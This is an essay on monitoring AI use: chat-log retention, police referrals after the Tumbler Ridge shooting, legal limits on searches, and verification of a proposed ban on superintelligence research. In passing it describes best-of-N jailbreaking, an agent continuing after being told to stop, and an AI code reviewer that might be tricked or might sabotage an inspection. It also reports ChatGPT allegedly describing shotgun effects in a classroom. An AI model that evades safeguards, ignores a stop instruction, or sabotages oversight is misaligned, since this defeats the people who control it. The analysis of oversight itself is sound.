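A developer usually knows very little about a customer beyond what the customer types. If it could scan a user's chatbot conversations only when it already suspected that user, it would have to wait for tips from outside, and few other people see those conversations.

Checking one message at a time also misses some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A spying or extortion campaign may become visible only when software compares many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a danger from the model itself, an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop.

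Scanning every message is easier to justify than storing every message. The developer's computers must process a message to answer it, so a classifier that runs at the same time and stores nothing doesn't expose the message to anyone new. Once the company stores the message, an employee may read it, a thief may steal it or a court may demand it. But software can compare requests over several weeks only if someone keeps them, so the practical dispute is about who holds the records and for how long.

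The later stages do depend on suspicion. A reviewer normally reads a conversation only after it has been flagged, and OpenAI calls the police only if it sees signs of a credible and imminent threat. But in the invented example, fewer than 1% of flags are correct, so a flag is weak grounds for letting a stranger read someone's conversation.

### Zero retention and its exceptions

Businesses can avoid much of this storage by signing a zero-retention contract, under which the developer does not keep a prompt or its response once the response has been sent. Banks, hospitals and law firms want these contracts because they must keep their clients' information confidential.

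Anthropic restricted its contracts on 9 June 2026, and text from its most capable models must now be retained for 30 days on every platform that offers them. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies the rule to six models, the newest of which are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

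Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. Anthropic therefore worked with more than 100 of them to design an alternative. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for serious misuse or stolen passwords, and any flags go to the customer's staff. OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

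The contrast is smaller than it appears, because OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. The table shows the main arrangements for businesses that use the models through a programming interface (API).

| Arrangement | What the developer keeps | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | OpenAI reviewers, if software flags it |
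| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or responses; the customer stores them | The customer; OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted prompts and responses | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires a review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | OpenAI reviewers |
| Anthropic, most capable models | All prompts and responses for 30 days; flagged ones for longer | A small group of approved reviewers |
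| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | No prompts or responses, if the customer chooses to store them | The customer's staff |

Safety Retention most resembles a suspicion trigger, because OpenAI can impose it on a specific customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. This is fair to innocent businesses, but it also warns any customer that is misusing the system.

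AI developers keep some records even under a zero-retention contract. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that a bank's employee asked something suspicious without having the text of the question. OpenAI keeps any image that may show child sexual abuse until a person has checked it, because US law requires the company to report such material.

People who pay for their own accounts cannot get these contracts. Someone who asks Claude about a cancer diagnosis on a personal plan cannot hold the chat under their own encryption keys, as a bank can with its records. Anthropic's 2025 consumer policy let the company keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google's policy that year let it keep Gemini chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, if human reviewers had read them. Google also stored Gemini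 API prompts for 55 days to look for abuse.

### Chat logs in a copyright lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might show the chatbot reproducing articles. OpenAI normally removes a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, but under the order it had to keep these too. Business customers with zero-retention contracts were exempt.

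OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. The court then ordered the company to give the other side in the copyright case a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Hardly any of the users whose conversations became possible evidence had anything to do with the dispute.

A court can override a company's promise to use records only for safety, just as it can override an evaluator's contract. Deleting records sooner gives better protection but leaves less evidence for someone with a legitimate claim.

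### Studying groups of conversations

Developers can learn something about misuse without showing anyone individual conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, which uses a model to summarise each conversation and leave out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries. Analysts see a description of a group only if the group is large enough not to identify one person.

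Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude and also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation had broken the rules. To close those accounts, Anthropic had to trace the network back to its members, so the system protects privacy only if the company strictly limits who can do this. Anthropic has since used Clio to study how people use AI at work, and OpenAI's researchers used automated classifiers in 2025 to study ChatGPT conversations without reading them.

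Clio would not identify a lone user planning an attack, because its minimum group size would hide that person. Private Safety Processing can single out an account, but OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the problem. That is enough for them to cut off access, but they can hardly judge whether a threat is credible. A business customer can read the conversation and decide whom to call, but when someone uses ChatGPT at home, only an OpenAI employee could review it.

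### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and a sibling at home, then six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account for violating OpenAI's usage policy but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified the activity as "furtherance of violent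 activities".

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports a stronger claim, untested in court, from a lawsuit British Columbia filed in California in September. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused.

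OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history. Days after the province announced its suit, a news article reported alleged exchanges, including one in which ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If the article is accurate, the decision not to call the police will be harder to defend.

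OpenAI's scan had found the account without any prior suspicion, so wider monitoring would not have helped at that point. The company had set its threshold for a referral too high. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account if it discovered it today.

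O'Leary wrote that experts had helped refine the criteria "several months ago", which appears to place at least part of the change before the shooting. If OpenAI had then rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have reported this account in time. She did not mention a recheck. A recheck would have intruded on few people, all already under suspicion, but OpenAI could have done it only if it had kept their conversations.

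After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to review its detection thresholds periodically. The minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for keeping these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

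The province's lawsuit claims that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. This is possible but uncertain. Castanet reports that the police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns. The police could have combined a report from OpenAI with what they already knew, but their earlier visits had not prevented the attack.

A lower threshold would also mean more reports about harmless people. In the invented example, suppose it led investigators to refer 95% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. The police would receive about 14 more reports about people planning violence and 25 more about people who were not. That seems worthwhile if an officer begins with a few careful questions, but it would be much harder to defend if each report led to an armed raid.

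O'Leary also promised transparency about reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and one of 10 emergency requests. The page's headline figures do not include how often OpenAI itself approached the police about planned violence, so outsiders cannot tell how the new threshold works in practice.

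Canada may soon regulate these decisions. Bill C-34 would require crisis protocols for chatbot conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses in November.

### When a company's search becomes a government search

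Under the private search doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not stop a private company from scanning its own service. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that a company's search can still count as the government's if officials encourage it or take part in it enough.

The Supreme Court applied this idea to railways in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules permitted, but did not require, some of the drug tests that railways gave their workers. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, partly because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. A US official who pressed an AI company to scan for a certain kind of conversation could therefore create a constitutional problem even without a new law.

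Congress avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report any they find to a national centre, but they don't have to look for it. OpenAI explains that the centre reviews each report and sends it to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Appeals courts have accepted this arrangement, and one wrote in *United States v. Rosenow* that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

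Congress could require developers to report credible plans for mass violence that they happen to discover. US law generally allows a provider to tell the authorities about an immediate danger of death or serious injury but does not clearly require it. As de Mello Barreto notes, some companies may avoid such a duty by choosing not to look. They could also run models on users' own devices, where the company would see nothing.

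If a company keeps its employees from reading users' conversations, a police officer may be the first person to see a chat that an automated system flags, and the user would have a stronger argument that the officer needed a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because nobody at Google had opened them. Other appeals courts have taken a different view in similar cases.

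The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 provides a model for mandatory records. It requires banks to keep certain records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above set thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered that officials still needed legal process to get the records, and that the rules covered specific kinds of transactions with a clear link to law enforcement.

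A similar law for AI could cover attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. A bank can identify a large cash payment by checking the amount, but a conversation has no equivalent number, and a virologist and a terrorist might ask the same question. Someone would therefore have to define "high-risk" in words and use software to apply the definition.

Older decisions held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend this rule to records of where someone's mobile phone had been. De Mello Barreto identifies three considerations that courts have drawn from the case: how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether collection is automatic and hard to escape. Chatbot conversations are clearly revealing, much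 more so than bank records. The third consideration favours users less, because they choose what to type, although this may change as AI becomes part of ordinary work software. De Mello Barreto thinks a law requiring blanket monitoring could be constitutionally suspect.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. Under that protection, a law may intrude on privacy only as much as is reasonably necessary for its purpose.

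### Logs of AI agents at work

An AI agent has a much weaker claim to privacy than a person, and few people would object if OpenAI monitored all of its internal agents' traffic. But an agent's log contains the instructions it received as well as the commands it ran, so anyone who reads the log also learns what the employee using the agent wanted.

Suppose the worried engineer in the hypothetical training run asks a coding agent to count the notes that discuss the scoring program, then asks it whether company policy allows her to mention the notes to METR. The log now shows that she is worried and is thinking of telling an outsider, perhaps before she has spoken to any colleague.

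Employers may keep such records for years. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on employees' own machines, unless the employer sets a different period. By comparison, Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for only 30 days to look for misuse. Sessions under a zero-retention arrangement are also kept out of the employer's archive.

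Enterprise Frontier Safeguards protects the employer's privacy more than the employee's. Flags go to the customer's own staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the engineer's question, but her company's security team might. Anthropic reports that businesses already monitor staff for insider risks and want help extending that monitoring to agents. One system could easily end up monitoring both staff and agents.

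An employer cannot hide employees' instructions to an agent from everyone, because if the agent deletes a customer database, investigators need to know whether an employee asked it to. But they could check the agent's actions first and read the instructions only when an action needs explaining. They would then read the engineer's question about METR only if the agent did something odd in the same session.

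## Verifying international limits on AI research

An employer can search its own computers, and a regulator can demand records from companies on its territory. A government has no such power over researchers in another country unless that country has agreed to inspections in a treaty.

Some AI safety researchers want governments to sign an international agreement banning the research most likely to lead to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking. The signatories would have to check on one another. Arms-control inspectors have decades of experience with such checks, but their routine inspections missed a secret weapons programme, and governments have rarely dared to request inspections based on suspicion.

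### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing, even in countries with a perfect record. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, so it can monitor stored uranium without keeping a person beside it.

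Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. During the 1980s, inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings at the same research centre. Inspectors learned how far this work had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. Countries that accept it give the agency more information about their nuclear industry and let inspectors look for undeclared material. Something minor may prompt a visit, such as equipment that does not fit a factory's stated purpose. Inspectors usually give a day's notice and may interview the people who run the site. The protocol is probably the most useful precedent for an AI treaty, because it lets inspectors ask awkward questions without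 accusing anyone of cheating.

The agency also has an older and stronger power, the special inspection, for cases that routine visits cannot settle. It has rarely used this power, which in the early 1990s worked only where the government wanted inspectors to find something. In 1992 Romania's new government requested a special inspection to expose secret plutonium work under the dictatorship it had replaced. A year later, after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium in North Korea, the agency demanded access to two sites there. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

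### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons stores, because some chemicals have both lawful and military uses. They had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The inspected country has no right to refuse (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The treaty organisation's executive council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Otherwise, a team of specially designated inspectors arrives, presents its mandate and agrees on the site's boundary with the host. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its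 arrival in the country, and the team can check vehicles leaving the site while it waits.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not ask for an inspection. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria after a reported chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

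Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious. The accused country can then cite the result as proof of innocence, even if it spent the four and a half days cleaning up. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and may soon face a demand to inspect one of its own laboratories. In the inspection game, an auditor who is penalized for finding nothing checks less often. A government considering a request is in a similar position, because an accusation that finds no support could harm its alliances and trade.

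The power may still deter some cheating, since a government planning a secret factory cannot be sure that the power will go unused. The lack of requests does not show whether it has deterred any cheating.

### Managed access

Countries accepted such intrusive inspections partly because they can protect their secrets during a visit. Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit a chemical test to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that the host only has to give access needed to establish facts relevant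 to the suspected breach.

Managed access works well for chemicals because a nerve agent leaves traces on a wall, and a test for those traces reveals little else. At an AI company, nearly all the evidence would be in the papers and computers that managed access lets the host hide. Random selection would not help much, because an inspector who opened 20 of a company's 200 code repositories would have a one-in-ten chance of opening the one that mattered. An AI treaty could borrow the principle of showing only what is relevant, but inspectors would need a way to search a computer without reading everything on it.

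### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their draft starts from the view that building superhuman AI with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Many experts think the danger is smaller. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a ban, though they accept that governments are not ready to agree to one.

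The draft would prohibit training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site. Inspectors could monitor these sites continuously, even if they didn't suspect anyone of a violation.

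The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. AI for medical diagnosis, climate modelling and other specific uses would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections, borrowed from chemical weapons control, for suspected secret sites. An inspection would require credible information about dangerous activity, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve every inspection by consensus. The article makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site. A cheating country would find it much harder to obstruct inspections under the chemical weapons rule, which lets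 them go ahead unless a large majority objects.

The United States and China would also run their own checks, and the treaty's technical body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered. This might help the two rivals trust the system, but it goes against minimisation for everyone else. A French company's trade secrets, for example, could reach the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

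### Why a secret project could be small

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power researchers needed to develop 36 techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed about half of them. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

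The draft treaty would let people own up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Scher considers groups as small as eight effectively undetectable.

The figure is uncertain because Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures, and studied only the first main stage of training. The amount of hardware used to develop new techniques was also roughly doubling each year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s. But researchers facing a ban might learn to manage with less hardware.

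A secret group would eventually want to test its ideas on a larger computer, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs at declared sites and look for unpublished methods. These reviews could stop a group from developing a banned technique in secret and then using it at a large declared data centre, but would not stop a group that has a secret data centre.

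Tracking the people might be easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A treaty covering everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would apply to millions of people. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter, and guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If so, most of the people being monitored would be obeying the law.

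### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms in four groups, and ranks each group by a rough judgement of costs and benefits:

- Eight are for finding or discouraging covert projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves capable of banned research and accept monitoring. These include auditors and reviews of research before publication.
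- Five check what declared chips are doing.
- Three try to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

Scher does not endorse the whole list and warns that some items may prove undesirable. The list also does not specify which research a treaty should ban, although that choice would determine how many innocent people the treaty affects.

Suppose that after a ban, the engineer from the hypothetical training run takes a job writing software that reads X-rays. Her new work is lawful, and the draft treaty encourages it. But she still knows how to train a frontier model, so she would probably count as a "high-risk" researcher. Of the six mechanisms below, only the warrant would require any suspicion of her or her employer.

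| Mechanism | Does it need suspicion? | Whose lawful work it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | No | Anyone at the organisation, including staff who only run older models |
| Automated code review | No, though software must flag something before a person looks | Programmers and researchers |
| Employee-monitoring software | No | Anyone with a monitored work device |
| Interviews | No | Researchers in nearby fields, and those who have left the field |
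| International warrants | Yes | The suspect, and colleagues whose files are in the same place |
| Polygraphs | No | Researchers, and officials who might know of a secret project |

**Resident auditors.** The verification authority would place full-time auditors inside selected organisations. Scher cites the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as a precedent. The draft treaty goes further by taking the auditors from the United States and China, so a Chinese auditor could work at an American AI company and vice versa. Companies already worry that METR's staff might take secrets to a competitor, and they would find a foreign government's auditor much harder to accept.

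In automated code review, an AI system would check all of an organisation's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors would see only the possible breaches it reported, such as a new training algorithm in a program. In the engineer's case, the system would read everything she wrote, but a person would look at her work only if the system mistook her X-ray program for something banned.

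Inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI into missing a breach. The AI might also sabotage the review. Even without tricks or sabotage, an inspector who saw only the warning "new training algorithm" could not tell whether it was correct. Someone would have to read the code to check, and if the warning was wrong, that person would have seen a lawful trade secret.

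**Employee-monitoring software** on work devices would record what researchers do. Employers already run similar software, but here outside inspectors would oversee the results, perhaps with automated analysis so that they rarely saw the raw records. Someone breaking the ban could switch to a private laptop, so Scher also lists secure workplaces where staff may not bring personal devices. Even an engineer working on X-rays could then have to work in a room designed for state secrets.

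Under the draft treaty, officials from the United States and China would interview researchers and ask whether they had done any banned work since the treaty began. A researcher's own government could send someone to observe. The observer might protect her from threats by a foreign official, but would also make it very hard for her to reveal a project run by her own government. She would need another way to report it. Scher and colleagues propose anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

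Inspectors with evidence of banned research could ask for an international warrant to search a building, its computers and its files. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might decide whether to grant it. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could find good written evidence.

A judge might also reduce the political risk that has kept governments from using challenge inspections. The request would look more like a legal application than an accusation by a rival, and the judge could examine secret intelligence in private. But the judge would still need a source of evidence, and the host government would still have to let the inspectors in.

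**Polygraphs.** Examiners would use lie detectors as an extra check during interviews. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown that the tests work for screening. The catalogue includes them because even a weak signal might prompt a closer look.

That is a poor argument for testing tens of thousands of people, because false positives would far outnumber correct flags, as they do when a company screens its whole staff. If 50 of 30,000 researchers were breaking the ban, and a test flagged 80% of liars and 10% of truthful people, examiners would flag 40 offenders and 2,995 innocent researchers. If each follow-up took one investigator two days, investigating the innocent researchers would take about 6,000 working days.

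### How Scher deals with privacy

Scher counts privacy among the costs when ranking the mechanisms, but doesn't score it separately. The catalogue mostly relies on automation to protect privacy. In the conclusion, Scher warns that governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly.

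These warnings are sensible but general. Scher does not say how long inspectors could keep an engineer's records, whether the engineer's own government could use them in a tax case, or how the engineer could challenge a false flag. Although a catalogue of 28 options cannot settle all of these questions, a treaty would have to do so before anyone installed the software.

Scher ranks whistleblowing first among ways to find covert projects, and it intrudes on almost nobody. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, which inspectors already know where to find, Scher prefers automated code review and automated checks on how people use AI models.

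### Watching chips instead of people

Other proposals focus on hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on AI training above a set amount of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor how countries regulate their largest training runs. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

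Belfield argues that AI hardware may be even easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

Some chip checks reveal very little about lawful work. Belfield describes a cryptographic test that lets an auditor check whether a chip is busy without learning what it is computing. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow network cables. Training a large model requires moving far more data between chips than running a finished one does, so slow cables could prevent training while letting a company continue to serve its customers, without an inspector having to read anything.

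Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also consider a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any restrictions on research. Rival countries could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory had stayed closed. But sparing researchers in this way would have a serious drawback, because hospitals, weather services and everyone else would also get no new AI chips.

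Chip monitoring becomes less effective as training methods improve. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the general trend is clearer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about half a chip after three years to give the same protection.

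Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible. Their main reason for restricting research is that governments would eventually have to do it if methods kept improving. Monitoring tens of thousands of specialists now might avoid the need to monitor everyone else later. But if the ban on research fails, governments may end up monitoring both the specialists and the home computers.

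Chip monitoring can also turn into monitoring of people. Once AI models can do banned research themselves, knowing that a data centre is running finished models is no longer enough. Scher's catalogue includes software that would look for banned research in every prompt and answer, including a person's questions to a chatbot about a cancer diagnosis.

### Objections to monitoring researchers

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse a system for tracking researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because a superintelligence controlled by its makers could give one to ten people unrivalled power. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, international control and openness about how officials use those powers. Their comparison of the two dangers will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would be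 accepting a sure loss of privacy to prevent something they do not expect to happen.

Verification would also discourage lawful research. An engineer who knows that foreign officials review work near the ban's limits may avoid a useful medical project because it looks too much like a banned one. Scher and colleagues want a narrow ban and a body that answers researchers' questions about what the ban covers. This would help, but the same body could change the ban's limits, so a project might be lawful when it started and banned before it was finished.

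Monitoring could also miss the people it is meant to catch. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them away from classified research. The most closely watched people would then be those at open companies in cooperative countries, who are the least likely to be hiding a state programme. AI systems that can do research would make the problem worse, because a government could run copies of a model instead of recruiting researchers.

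Barnett thinks that as long as secret projects still need human experts, governments could struggle to recruit leading researchers without anyone noticing. Other countries could watch for such recruitment without reading private messages. Scher points out that the IAEA already studies published scientific papers for signs of nuclear work, and a sudden stop in publishing can be as informative as a paper. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

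## How oversight of AI developers compares with state surveillance

Courts have spent decades deciding when a government may watch people without suspecting them of anything. Their rulings are a good guide to how AI companies should treat staff and users, who are also individuals with little power over whoever is watching. The rulings are much less useful for deciding how to monitor a large company's training records, because most of the reasons for protecting a person from the state do not apply to a corporation.

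### Warrants against one person

American police who want to tap a phone need a judge's order. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of serious crimes, and must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed or probably would fail. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that whoever authorises secret phone tapping must be able to check that there is a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned.

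Congress tightened the rules for American intelligence agencies in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It acted after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, according to Senate testimony by Elizabeth Goitein (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026). FISA's original rules, which still apply inside the United States, require a special court to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 606 targets under FISA's probable-cause rules in 2025, including 49 "US persons", mostly citizens and permanent residents (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026).

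### Bulk interception and the eight criteria

An agency that taps an undersea cable is looking for people it does not yet know about, so it cannot name a suspect beforehand. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that American and British agencies were intercepting communications in bulk. Sixteen journalists and organisations challenged the British programme, and the European Court of Human Rights gave its final ruling in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021).

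The court accepted bulk interception in principle. It thought that requiring reasonable suspicion suits criminal investigations better than searches for unknown threats. Milford (2021), a barrister, explains that governments have wide freedom to choose a type of interception but much less over its safeguards. The court divided the process into four stages, which 5 Essex Chambers' *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021) lists as interception, filtering, examination, and continued storage and use. Privacy needs more protection at each successive stage, because an analyst reading one person's email intrudes more than a computer discarding it.

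A national law on bulk interception must define eight things clearly:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on how long interception and storage last, and when the agency must destroy the material
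7. supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with breaches
8. independent review afterwards, also with power to deal with breaches

The court found that Britain's system failed because a minister rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, applications did not list the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve in advance the search terms that identified a particular person. It also found that the system gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material.

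All eight criteria concern procedure, so a government could meet them all and still intercept almost everything. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) also points out that the court no longer treats access to the data as a separate interference with privacy.

The criteria do not bind a private company in California, but they are useful for examining one. OpenAI reportedly uses software to search all its employees' messages for the source of a leak after a news article appears. The article provides the grounds for the search, and the software selects the material. But there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI authorises the search, supervises it or reviews it afterwards. Because it aims to find a reporter's source, the search also resembles the kind for which the court wanted the most protection.

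### Stored records in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about laws that make phone and internet companies store everyone's records in case the police want them later. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down an EU directive that required companies to keep them for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that countries may not require companies to store everyone's records, even to fight serious crime, though they may require it for particular people or places.

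*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) made an exception for a genuine and serious threat to national security. An order to keep data under this exception must have a time limit and be open to review by a court or independent body. By this reasoning, a law that forced AI companies to keep every chat for the police would probably fail in the EU, because a chat reveals far more than a call record. The rulings offer less guidance on companies that keep chats for their own safety checks.

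### Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each one. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism, foreign governments or the drug trade. The FISA court reviews the certifications and procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. American service providers must hand over messages to and from the email addresses or phone numbers the agencies specify. The NSA also scans internet traffic entering and leaving the country for those messages.

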